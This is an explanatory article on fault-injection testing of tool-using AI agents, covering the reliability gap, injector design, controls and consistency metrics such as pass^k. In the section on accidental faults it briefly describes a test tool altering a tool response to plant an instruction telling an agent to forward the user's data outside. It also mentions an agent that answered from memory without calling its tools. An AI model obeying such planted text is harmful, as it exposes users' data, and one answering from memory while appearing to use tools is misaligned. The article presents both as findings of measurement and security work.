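# How far AI systems' reliability falls below their benchmark performance when faults are injected

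## What do nominal capability, operational reliability and fault injection mean?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Developers mostly score agents in test environments where every tool works. Fault injection means deliberately making some of those tools time out, refuse requests or return wrong data, and measuring how far the score falls.

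*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a test suite for tool-using agents, gives a flight-booking agent four tools, which search for flights, hold a flight, confirm the booking and fetch the itinerary. When a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, the model has no timetable, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and the details to pass to it. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the request to the search service and puts the answer into the text that the model reads next. After a handful of rounds the model stops, and a checking program inspects the simulated reservation system. The task counts as solved if the system holds a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. The agent's benchmark score is the share of tasks it solves.

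Suppose the search service takes too long, and the harness receives a timeout instead of a list of flights. The harness may repeat the call without involving the model. Or it may pass the error text to the model, which may then try again, ask for a different date, tell the traveller that no flights exist, or try to confirm a flight number it has made up. Some of these responses lead to a correct booking. A benchmark whose search service always answers doesn't show which response is likely, so instead of the usual figure Gupta wants the percentage of bookings that succeed over a thousand runs, with requests phrased in varied ways and services that occasionally fail.

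### Faults and failures

Dependability engineers use separate words for the timeout and the missed booking, though everyday speech calls both failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), sets out definitions that committees on fault-tolerant computing had been working on since 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. For the booking agent, the timeout is the fault, the error is the missing list of flights in the agent's information, and the failure is the wrong or missing reservation.

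The taxonomy gives two reasons why many errors never become failures. First, the system may contain redundancy, deliberate or accidental, such as a retry rule in the harness or a second tool that also lists flights. Second, the damaged part of the state may not matter, because the agent never needs it or a later, correct result overwrites it. A fault-injection test of an agent measures how often an injected fault does not lead to a failure that reaches the user.

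The label an event gets depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The timeout is a failure of the search service and a fault from the agent's point of view. If the agent then books the wrong day, its own failure becomes a fault for whatever relies on the booking, such as a company's expense software. Avižienis and colleagues describe this propagation for components of every kind. When an agent's harness retries a call and succeeds, the model never encounters the fault, so the resulting score measures the model and the harness together. A model's score under faults is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the harness handled them.

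The same taxonomy also classifies faults by duration and visibility, which both affect what an agent can do about them. A transient fault clears by itself, so a later attempt can succeed, while a permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody outside the run repairs it. A signalled fault produces an error message or a timeout, while a silent fault produces a well-formed result that is wrong, stale or incomplete, such as a correctly formatted list of yesterday's fares. Repeating the call is a good response to a transient, signalled fault, but it doesn't fix a permanent one, and a silent fault gives the agent no obvious reason to retry.

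### Nominal capability, stressed success and the gap

Nominal capability, C, is the success rate when every tool and service works as specified. Stressed success, S, is the success rate while a tester injects faults at rates the test sets. The reliability gap is the difference, in percentage points. For an invented agent with 100 tasks:

C = 90 of 100 = 90%, and S = 72 of 100 = 72%

C − S = 18 percentage points

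We can also state the loss as a ratio, in which case this agent keeps 72/90, or 80%, of its nominal capability. The two measures can rank agents differently. A weaker agent that falls from 40% to 25% has a smaller gap, 15 points instead of 18, but keeps only 62.5% of its nominal capability. An agent that solves nothing has no gap, so a small gap is a good result only when C is reasonably high.

Both numbers also depend on what the tester counts as a failure. Suppose the search service stays down for the whole run, and the agent stops and tells the traveller so. A check of the reservation system finds no booking and marks the task as failed. Under the approach in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), the same response would probably count as a success. The paper holds that a system should be credited with a success when it detects that its reasoning lacks support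 and abstains or hands over to a person instead of inventing a conclusion. It also argues that a claim about reliability is meaningless without a failure definition, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

The word "reliability" is confusing because authors use it for different quantities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, uses it only for consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and uses "robustness" for success under perturbation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts consistency and robustness as separate dimensions of reliability, each independent of raw capability. Consistency can be measured with every tool working, for example as pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all of k runs, and is not part of the definition of the gap.

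### Why stressed success is not yet operational reliability

The older engineering meaning of reliability is wider. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) uses an ISO definition, under which a reliable item can do its required job for a specified time, in a specified environment and under specified conditions of use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) applies a similar IEEE definition from 1990 to deployed agents, and reports that 38% of the practitioners it surveyed ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development priority. Under both definitions, a claim of reliability includes the conditions it applies to, so operational reliability is an agent's success rate over the mix of working and faulty conditions it meets in actual use.

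S comes from a mix of faults that the tester chose. For example, Gupta defines light, medium and heavy profiles in which roughly 5 to 10, 15 to 20 and 25 to 30 percent of tool calls go wrong. These rates don't come from the records of a particular airline's servers.

How much the choice matters is easy to work out for the invented agent above. Say each task takes five tool calls and the tester disturbed each call with a probability of 10%. This probability is the fault rate. The chance that a run escapes untouched is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so about 41 runs in 100 met at least one fault. If the untouched runs succeeded at the nominal 90%, they account for 53 of the 72 successes. The remaining 19 came from the 41 disturbed runs, a success rate of 46%. For any other setting, the expected success rate is then

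R = (1 − q) × C + q × D

where q is the share of runs that meet a fault and D is the success rate in those runs, 46% in this case. If real services disturb one call in a hundred, q is about 5% and R is about 88%, close to the benchmark score. If a bad afternoon disturbs three calls in ten, q is 83% and R drops to about 53%. The second figure is probably too kind, since at that rate many runs meet several faults and D itself would fall. The agent is the same throughout, and its measured S of 72% describes neither situation.

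Fault-injection experiments estimate the conditional probability that a system copes with a fault, given that one has occurred. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, explained that these probabilities must be combined with the rates at which faults occur to obtain the dependability of the whole system. Some recent work on agents leaves fault rates out of its terminology. Adam (2025), in *HB-Eval*, defined the gap as nominal success minus success under stress, and Adam (2026), in a second *HB-Eval* paper, calls success under injected faults "operational reliability".

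Combining the two is hard because the real rates are mostly missing. Pan and colleagues note that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, the number of hours or tool calls over which incidents accumulated, so incident counts can't be converted into rates. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) partly addresses this problem for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents call tools. It bases its mix of injected faults on incidents mined from 57,240 threads in 1,774 open-source repositories. This provides the proportions of different kinds of reported faults, but not the fault rate per call, because people don't open threads to report successful calls.

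### From chip pins to tool calls

Fault injection began with hardware. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) describe MESSALINE, a tool they built to inject faults at the pins of integrated circuits in a working prototype. They tried it on part of a computerised railway interlocking system, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, and on the communication system of Delta-4, a European distributed-computing project. Other engineers injected faults through software, corrupting code or data instead of electrical signals.

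Fault injection appealed to engineers because faults in well-built equipment are rare, and a team that waits for them learns slowly. The 1993 paper distinguishes using injected faults to find and repair defects in fault-tolerance mechanisms from using them to estimate how well those mechanisms will perform. Both uses have carried over to agents. With *AgentCheck* (2026), a developer can do the first by reproducing an agent's failure with one tool response altered and all others held constant, applying a fix, and running the agent again against the same fault. A published reliability gap is an estimate of the second kind, so it must meet the 1993 paper's requirement that testers sample both the faults and the workload from those expected in operation.

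Netflix engineers injected faults into a live system using Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines that were serving customers. It ran during working hours so that people were on hand to respond. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) turned this and related exercises into a general method, which they define as experimenting on a distributed system to gain confidence that it can withstand "turbulent conditions in production". They saw a need for it because engineers who test their own code are tempted to stay on the "happy path", where no input causes an error. They cite a study in which incorrect handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of catastrophic system failures.

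A chaos experiment is a controlled trial. In an example from Basiri and colleagues, the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching, fails for a small group of users and keeps working for a control group. The engineers then compare how many users in each group start a video each second. They expect little difference, because the interface can fall back to starting videos from the beginning. C corresponds to the control group and S to the experimental group. Similarly, checking the final reservation is like counting video starts, since both measure what reaches the user, regardless of what happened inside the system. Unlike the flight-booking tasks, which run in a simulation, Netflix's experiments used live traffic, which Basiri and colleagues insisted on because no test environment reproduces everything.

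Tests of this kind for language-model agents arrived in 2025 and 2026. Gupta cites Chaos Monkey as the inspiration for *ReliabilityBench*, whose injector sits between the agent and its tools and sometimes replaces a tool's response with an error or a damaged result. The move to agents changed the kinds of faults tested. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* points out that shutting down machines and delaying traffic acts below the level at which an agent reads its results. The content of a tool's response can also be faulty, such as a plausible but wrong value. An agent's reaction to a fault is also less predictable. Conventional software follows a programmer's instructions after a timeout, while an agent's model generates each step from the text it has at that point and may or may not call a tool that reveals the false information. *SSCBench* (2026) observes that two runs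 can therefore contain the same fault and end in the same outcome even though the agent had quite different information to work with.

### Accidental faults only

The reliability gap concerns accidental faults. The 2004 taxonomy defines a malicious fault from outside the system as an attack, and attacks on agents pass through the same channel as accidental faults. In one demonstration, *AgentCheck* alters a tool response that should have contained an invoice, inserting an instruction to forward the user's data to an outside address. The same software could have inserted a timeout instead. But an attacker picks the moment and wording that do the most harm, and changes both when a defence appears, so attacks have no stable fault rate to use in a formula such as the one for R. Security researchers measure a separate quantity, how often attacks succeed.

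Errors inside the model are also a separate matter. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in one of the model's numerical weights and keeps the tools fault-free, whereas S is measured with faults in the tools and the model unaltered. An oddly worded request is not a fault in this sense either, although Gupta tests both oddly worded requests and faults and reports the results separately.

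Researchers disagree about how large the gap is for accidental tool faults. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of its measurements of agent reliability, states that most models handle genuine technical failures gracefully, while Adam reports that ordinary agent designs lose much of their performance. Even careful testers using the same definitions can disagree, because the size of C − S depends on the tasks, the harness, the kinds of fault, the fault rate and the rule for what counts as a failure.

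## How is a fault-injection test of an AI agent carried out?

A tester usually starts by choosing tasks, each with an end state that a program can check. The tester then places an injector between the agent and its tools, and chooses which faults it produces, how often, and how long they last. Using a fixed random seed, the starting number for a pseudo-random generator, lets others repeat the test with the same faults. The agent attempts every task once with the faults switched off and once with them on, and the checking program scores both runs.

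### Choosing the tasks

Testers screen their tasks before injecting faults, because a badly written task fails with or without them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, started from 400 tasks in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and travel-booking services run as ordinary programs. Of these, 312 ran locally, had between three and ten user turns and came with a known correct sequence of calls. Kraishan drew 24 of them and fixed the list before running any trial. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, first ran all 100 of their synthetic tasks without faults so they could attribute later failures to the faults or to how the system handled them.

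### The injector

The injector is a small piece of software that the harness calls in place of the real tool. In simplified form:

```
function call_tool(tool, arguments):
    n = n + 1                              # position of this call in the run
    fault = plan.find(tool, arguments, n)  # plan fixed by task and seed

    if fault is none:
        result = tool.run(arguments)
    else if fault is signalled:
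        result = fault.error_message       # the real tool does not run
    else:
        result = fault.alter(tool.run(arguments))

    if fault is transient:
        plan.remove(fault)                 # the next attempt can succeed
    log.add(n, tool, arguments, fault, result)
    return result
```

If a tool call matches an entry in the fault plan, the injector returns the planned response. Otherwise, it forwards the call to the normal tool. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this central rule in its benchmark, ToolMaze. The agent needs no modification because it sees only the results.

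This invented example uses the booking agent from the previous section, which has tools for searching, holding, confirming and fetching the itinerary. The plan for the faulty run has one entry, to refuse the first request to hold a flight.

| Call | Clean run | Run with one rate-limit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: three Friday flights to Lisbon, the cheapest at €84 | Search: the same three flights |
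| 2 | Hold the €84 flight: hold reference H1 | Hold the €84 flight: "429 Too Many Requests" |
| 3 | Confirm H1: reservation confirmed | Hold the €84 flight again: hold reference H1 |
| 4 | Fetch itinerary: Lisbon, Friday, €84 | Confirm H1: reservation confirmed |
| 5 | | Fetch itinerary: Lisbon, Friday, €84 |

On call 2 of the faulty run, the hold tool does not run, so no seat is held. The injector deletes the entry from the plan and logs that the fault occurred. The agent then repeats the request, which succeeds. Both runs end with the same reservation and count as solved, but the faulty run takes one more call.

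If the agent had read the refusal as "no seats left" and stopped, the checking program would have marked the task as failed. A stressed score also depends partly on how many tool calls the tester allows. With a limit of four, the agent in the table would have run out of calls before fetching the itinerary, and would have failed if the task required that step. Kraishan stopped every run at 15 tool calls, and 23% of the runs without faults reached that limit.

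### Two axes for classifying faults

Zhu and colleagues cross the two distinctions from the previous section, between signalled and silent faults (explicit and implicit, in their terms) and between transient and permanent ones. Each combination has an example in flight booking:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Signalled** | The search tool returns "429 Too Many Requests" once and works on the next call. | Every call to the search tool returns "410 Gone", because its operator has retired it. |
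| **Silent** | One search response gives a wrong fare, and a second search gives the right one. | The search tool reads from a store that no longer updates, so every search returns last week's fares. |

After a transient refusal, the agent only needs to retry. After a permanent one, it needs another tool that does the same job, and if none exists, it should stop and report the problem. With a silent fault, the agent must first notice that a well-formed answer is wrong, for instance because the arrival time is earlier than the departure time. It can then choose between retrying and switching tools.

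An error message doesn't always show whether a fault is temporary or persistent. Gupta distinguishes a soft rate limit, which clears, from a hard one, such as a suspended account, which does not. An agent that sees only "request refused" may have to retry to find out which it has encountered. In the injector, the only difference is whether the fault's entry stays in the plan.

The two axes also leave out whether the action had already happened when the fault struck, which matters for tools that change something. In the table of calls above, the refusal arrived before any seat was held. If the hold had gone through and only the reply had been lost, the agent would have seen a timeout, and a retry might have held a second seat. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this case by replaying recorded tool calls and losing or delaying the reply after the action had taken effect. (An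 operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) Three simple designs for the software that executes the calls each performed the action more than once in 66 of 100 trials. A fuller design, which recorded each action and checked the target system before retrying, did so in none.

### Setting the rate and placing the faults

Some testers give each type of fault a probability per call. In an example configuration from *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the mild profile sets timeouts at 3%, rate limits at 1% and corrupted outputs at 2%, and the harsh profile raises them to 10%, 5% and 8%. The configuration includes a seed, so an identical run produces the same faults. But if the injector makes a fresh draw at each call, two agents with the same seed can meet different faults as soon as their calls differ. For example, if one agent searches twice before holding a flight and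 the other searches only once, a fault drawn for the second call hits the first agent's search tool and the other agent's hold tool.

Other testers choose in advance where the fault will occur. Zhu and colleagues attach each fault to a particular tool on the expected route through the task and fix the response that tool returns. When several tools can do the same job, the fault attaches to whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by choosing another tool. Kraishan's injector introduces one fault per task, on the first eligible call once the task reaches a set point, defined as half the number of user turns. Tasks had a median of five user turns, but their reference solutions took a median of seven calls, so faults tended to occur before the middle of the task, at a median of call 3.

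Injecting a fault into each call with some probability measures S, stressed success at that fault rate. Injecting a fault into nearly every run gives a result close to D, the success rate in disturbed runs. For the same agent and faults, D will usually be lower than S because S also includes runs without faults.

### Controls

The injector could affect the agent even without injecting faults, by slowing down calls or slightly changing the format of results. To check for this, testers can run the agent with the injector in place but set to inject no faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compares this pass-through condition with runs that have no injector, and finds no statistically significant difference in scores.

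The injector also needs testing. Before collecting data, Kraishan automatically checked for every task that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault fired exactly once and not too early, and that a corrupted answer left the underlying records unchanged. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults from agents' activity records, compares each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input to confirm that the fault left a distinguishing sign in the activity record.

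Tasks differ in difficulty, so testers compare each faulty run with a clean run of the same task and seed. Suppose the invented agent from the previous section, with C = 90% and S = 72%, produced these 100 pairs:

| | Solved with faults | Not solved with faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved clean** | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| **Not solved clean** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The gap is (22 − 4)/100, or 18 percentage points. Luck probably explains the 4 tasks that the agent solved only with faults present, since a timeout rarely helps. This suggests that luck may also explain some of the 22 losses.

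Discarding the 10 tasks that the agent couldn't solve clean would exaggerate the loss. In the table, the agent solves 68 of the remaining 90 tasks with faults injected, a loss of 24 points instead of 18, because the selection keeps clean runs that succeeded by luck but drops some faulty runs that did. *SSCBench* selects tasks this way, injecting a fault only where the agent has already solved the clean version, which suits its purpose of studying how agents come to rely on false information.

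The seed fixes the injector's behaviour but usually not the model's. Kraishan ran the models with their usual randomness, and two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a clean run 59.6% of the time. Timeouts therefore lowered agreement by less than 4 points, which is within the variation from run to run. Without the second clean run as a baseline, timeouts would have appeared to lower agreement by about 40 points. A repeated clean run is worth the extra compute because it prevents this error, and results from a test without one should be read with caution.

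The last control is a log of which faults fired. Xu's first experiment did not directly record whether a reply was lost or only delayed, so Xu had to class 500 trials on each of two computers as unknown. Xu then added receipts to the injector and ran a separate supplement of 500 planned trials on each computer.

### Runs that never meet a fault

A faulty run is one in which the injector was switched on. It may still contain no fault, because the agent never called the affected tool, because the random draw spared it, or because it answered without using tools at all. The formula from the previous section shows what such runs do to the result. If q is the share of runs that meet a fault,

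C − S = C − [(1 − q) × C + q × D] = q × (C − D)

The measured gap is the loss in runs that had a fault, multiplied by the share of runs that had one. For the invented agent, the score falls from 90 to 46 in runs that had a fault, a loss of 44 points. Only 41% of runs had a fault, so the measured gap is 44 × 0.41 ≈ 18 points.

Babu and Agrawal ran one of the strategies they compare, a fixed sequence of tool calls with no means of recovery, at fault rates from 0 to 50% per step. It completed 70.1% of tasks overall, but none in the runs where a fault was injected. The 70.1% is therefore the share of runs without an injected fault, and it does not measure fault tolerance.

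How often a planned fault fails to occur depends on the test's design. In *SSCBench*, 1,189 of 1,191 faults took effect. Kraishan's timeouts fired in 99% of runs, but faults tied to a specific tool fired in only 71% to 74%, and Kraishan excluded from the analysis 226 runs in which the planned fault never fired. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to have one, and leaving those runs out raises the measured drop in task score from 60% to 67%.

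If such runs are left out, the remaining runs are not a random sample, because the agent's behaviour partly determines whether it meets a fault. An agent that tends to answer from memory will avoid faults more often, and it may also be worse at the tasks. The safest practice is to report results both with and without these runs, give the share of runs that met a fault, and compare those runs with clean runs of the same tasks.

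### ToolMisuseBench

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) is a package that lets anyone run most of this procedure offline. It simulates four kinds of tools: document retrieval, file handling, scheduling, and databases in which the agent creates, reads, updates and deletes records. Of its 6,800 tasks, 5,000 are for developing agents, 800 for checking them during development, and 1,000 for the public test.

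Each task comes with an instruction, descriptions of the tools, a starting state, success criteria, a fault plan and a budget. The plan can trigger a fault on a named tool, on the nth call, on a pattern in the arguments, or with a seeded probability. Because the tools are deterministic as well, an agent that makes the same calls gets the same episode every time. The five classes of fault are:

- schema drift, in which a tool's expected inputs change, for example when a field gets a new name
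- rate limits
- timeouts
- authorisation failures, in which the tool refuses for lack of permission
- adversarial error rewriting, which makes the error message ambiguous

The budget limits steps, tool calls and retries. To count as solved, a task must satisfy all of its criteria. These cover the final state, such as whether a record exists with the right value, and sometimes the transcript, such as a minimum number of successful calls. Sigdel and Baral also define success within a cap of k calls:

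S(k) = (number of tasks solved with at most k tool calls) / (number of tasks)

An agent that gets there only by retrying endlessly scores poorly at small values of k.

They tested three agents, all of which follow hand-written rules. The first is a simple heuristic. The second adds automatic repair of badly formed arguments, and the third adds a light check against policy rules. The results on the 1,000 public test tasks were:

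| | Heuristic | With argument repair | With repair and policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Recovery, all tasks | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Average tool calls | 2.95 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Success, timeouts | 49.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Recovery, timeouts | 0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Success, schema drift | 50.3% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Recovery, schema drift | 0% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
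| Success, authorisation failures | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success, rate limits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The identical 25% scores are roughly the average of two fault classes at about 50% and two at zero, so they depend heavily on the mix of tasks. S(k) is also 25% at every cap tested, from 4 calls to 32, because every solved task took four calls or fewer.

Repair raised recovery from 0 to 25%, but the agents didn't complete more tasks overall. Sigdel and Baral conclude that recovery alone is insufficient when much of the test consists of failures that simple repair can't fix. They also found that agents with repair committed more policy violations under schema drift, and suggest that these agents over-corrected when the interface changed.

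These numbers are reference points for the benchmark and provide little evidence about language models, since none of the three agents contains one. They also don't give a reliability gap. Sigdel and Baral publish S but no fault-free score C for the same agents, so a reader can't tell how much of the 75% shortfall comes from the faults. The zeros are also hard to interpret, because if an agent lacks permission for an action and no other route exists, the task can't be completed and the best possible score is below 100%. ToolMaze addresses this by listing the valid routes through each task beforehand and giving credit for stopping when none remains.

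### What each way of scoring can miss

End-state checks are easy to run, repeatable and hard to dispute. Kraishan compares the final value of every field in the environment with its value after a clean run, and counts the task as recovered only if all of them match. But the check covers only what the agent changes. If a traveller asks what a flight costs and the agent passes on a corrupted fare, the reservation system ends in the same state as if the agent had answered correctly.

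The final state also doesn't always show how the agent reached it. In some of Xu's trials, the agent updated a support ticket, and repeating an update can leave the ticket with the same final value. Xu found the repetitions by having the target system keep its own log of every operation. A flight-booking test needs a similar precaution, because a check for a confirmed reservation in the right name will pass even if there are two.

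For open-ended tasks, testers often have a second language model grade the answer against a rubric. This method assesses what the agent tells the user, but it can give high scores to the wrong behavior. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, an agent that converted units from memory received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling its task, while an agent that honestly reported that its map search was unavailable received 0 on every measure. The first answer may well have been right, but the agent called no tools, so its score doesn't measure fault tolerance.

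Judges also have trouble telling whether a fault affected the agent or was merely present. In *SSCBench*, a model judge given a description of the specific fault wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent encountered the false information but didn't rely on it, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. For a similar reason, *AgentCheck* treats its judge's count of how often faults spread as an upper bound.

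Narrower questions improve a judge's agreement with human coders. Kraishan first asked a judge to sort agents' reactions into three categories, and its agreement with a human coder was poor, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Asking only whether the agent treated the result as a problem raised kappa to 0.69. That is good enough to compare conditions, though individual labels will often be wrong.

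Recovery counts measure only what happens after a fault. Zhu and colleagues take the runs in which the agent encountered a fault and count those where it retried successfully, found another route or sensibly gave up. This separates the ability to recover from general competence, but an agent can recover from the fault and then fail the task for another reason.

The denominator of a recovery rate also needs checking. Babu and Agrawal define the rate as recovered failures divided by detected failures, which leaves out faults the system didn't notice, but their published figures seem to be divided by all runs instead. In one experiment, three versions of their system completed 99.3%, 95.7% and 100% of tasks, with recovery rates of 32.3%, 28.7% and 33.0%. The completion rate minus the recovery rate is 67.0% for each version, which would make sense if 67% of runs needed no recovery and the recovery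 rate were a share of all runs. If so, the first version recovered in 32.3 of every 33 runs that needed it, or about 98%, rather than the 32.3% shown in the table.

"Recovery" can also refer to different events. *SSCBench* distinguishes preventing an error, later dropping a false belief, and repairing the damage. An agent that books the wrong day, rereads the reservation and apologises has dropped the false belief but has not repaired the damage, because the traveller still has a ticket for the wrong day.

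## How does fault tolerance differ from consistency over repeated runs?

Consistency is how reliably an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under unchanged conditions, while fault tolerance is how well it copes when something goes wrong, such as a tool breaking. An agent can have either without the other. The two are easy to confuse because some researchers report fault-injection results using measures that others designed for consistency.

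### Three measures of consistency

Suppose the flight-booking agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each run. If the runs are independent, all k runs succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging these probabilities over every task in a benchmark gives pass^k and pass@k, respectively. An agent with p = 0.8 on every task has a pass^3 of 51% and a pass@3 of 99%. At k = 1, both equal the mean success rate, which is nominal capability if every tool works and stressed success if the tester injects faults.

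Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can generate many candidate programs, test them and keep one that passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get each case right. In the benchmark, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model while it looks up and changes records in a simulated shop or airline. The conversation's wording varies between runs, but the customer's request and the correct final state of the database stay the same. The best agent tested, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61% of the 115 shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Injected faults don't explain this drop, since Gupta's comparison of benchmarks lists τ-bench as measuring consistency without injecting any.

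If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. It reached 25% because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. We therefore can't calculate a benchmark's pass^k by raising its mean score to the power k, and testers have to run each task several times. For a task with c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues use these estimates and then average them over tasks:

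pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With 4 successes in 5 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. More runs make the estimate more precise. *τ-bench* used at least three runs per task for its main results, while *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, used 20 for each of 507 tasks.

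*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a different measure, outcome consistency, which is the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a run of the task succeeds. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two runs of a task have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the task's score is one less than twice that probability.

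An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency but zero for pass^k. Outcome consistency also tends to be too high when the number of runs is small, because a few runs can agree by chance. Over the five runs that the Princeton team used, a task with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average, although its true outcome consistency is 0.

### Agents with one property and not the other

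Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. The brittle agent books every flight correctly when its tools work and fails every time the search tool is down. The erratic agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on each task, with or without faults.

| | Brittle agent, tools working | Brittle agent, search tool down | Erratic agent, either condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 100% | 0% | 60% |
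| pass@3 | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| pass^3 | 100% | 0% | 22% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

The brittle agent is perfectly consistent in both conditions but has a reliability gap of 100 points, while the erratic agent has no gap. A tester who only reran tasks with working tools would find nothing wrong with the brittle agent. One who looked only at the gap would recommend the erratic agent, even though it fails four bookings in ten.

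*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* contrasts an agent like the erratic one with a selective agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks. Both have the same mean success rate, but the selective agent has an outcome consistency of 1, and its pass^3 and pass@3 are both 60%. The selective agent is easier to manage because an operator can learn which bookings it gets wrong and send those to a person.

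Real agents can also tolerate faults without being consistent. All 15 models the Princeton team tested had low outcome consistency, but most lost little success when faults were injected. The team had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on shared servers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

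*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents solved no task in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. In another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it either solved a task in all three attempts or failed it in all three. These agents were consistent, but their consistency does not show how they would respond to a broken tool.

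"Unchanged conditions" are also hard to guarantee. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A run that fails because its machine is short of resources has failed from a fault the tester didn't inject. A tester who doesn't log such faults will count them as inconsistency in the agent.

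### How faults in single calls add up over three runs

A simple model connects the fault rate per call to the success rate per run:

p = p0 × (1 − f × (1 − r))^n

In this formula, p0 is the success rate without faults, f is the fault rate, r is the probability that the agent recovers from a fault, and n is the number of tool calls in a run. Each call has probability f × (1 − r) of an unrecovered fault, and a run can succeed only if it has no unrecovered faults.

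Take an agent with p0 = 0.95 and r = 0.95 that makes 14 calls per run, at a fault rate of 0.2:

f × (1 − r) = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

(1 − 0.01)^14 = 0.87

p = 0.95 × 0.87 = 0.83

The agent meets almost three faults in an average run and recovers from 19 out of 20 of them. It still loses 12 points of mean success, because a run of 14 calls gives it many chances to hit the one fault it can't handle. Its pass^3 falls much further, from 0.86 to 0.56, while its pass@3 stays above 0.99. Higher fault rates continue the pattern:

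| Fault rate | Mean success | pass^3 | pass@3 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | >0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Only the success rate per run, p, changed, so the difference between the pass^3 and pass@3 columns is a matter of arithmetic. When p is near 0.95, a one-point drop in mean success lowers pass^3 by about 2.7 points and pass@3 by less than a hundredth of a point. The effect reverses for a weak agent with p = 0.2, where the same drop lowers pass^3 by about 0.1 points and pass@3 by 1.9 points.

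Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, uses a 20-sided die to show how easy it is to score well on pass@k. Any given number comes up on 5% of rolls, but the chance of rolling it at least once in 100 rolls is 99.4%. Brooker prefers pass^k for most agents, because people don't accept one success in ten tries, but would keep pass@k for simple tasks with reliable automatic checks and no person in the loop.

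Outcome consistency can mislead in the opposite direction, by rising again when faults make an agent fail nearly every time. Suppose the agent in the example never recovers from a fault, so r = 0. At a fault rate of 0.2, its mean success drops to 4%, but its outcome consistency is 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 it had without faults.

The model depends on several assumptions:

- Faults strike each call independently and at the same rate.
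- The agent is equally likely to recover from every fault, whatever its type and however many came before.
- Recovery adds no further calls that could themselves go wrong.
- One unrecovered fault is enough to ruin a run.
- Every task has the same p, and the three runs of a task are independent.

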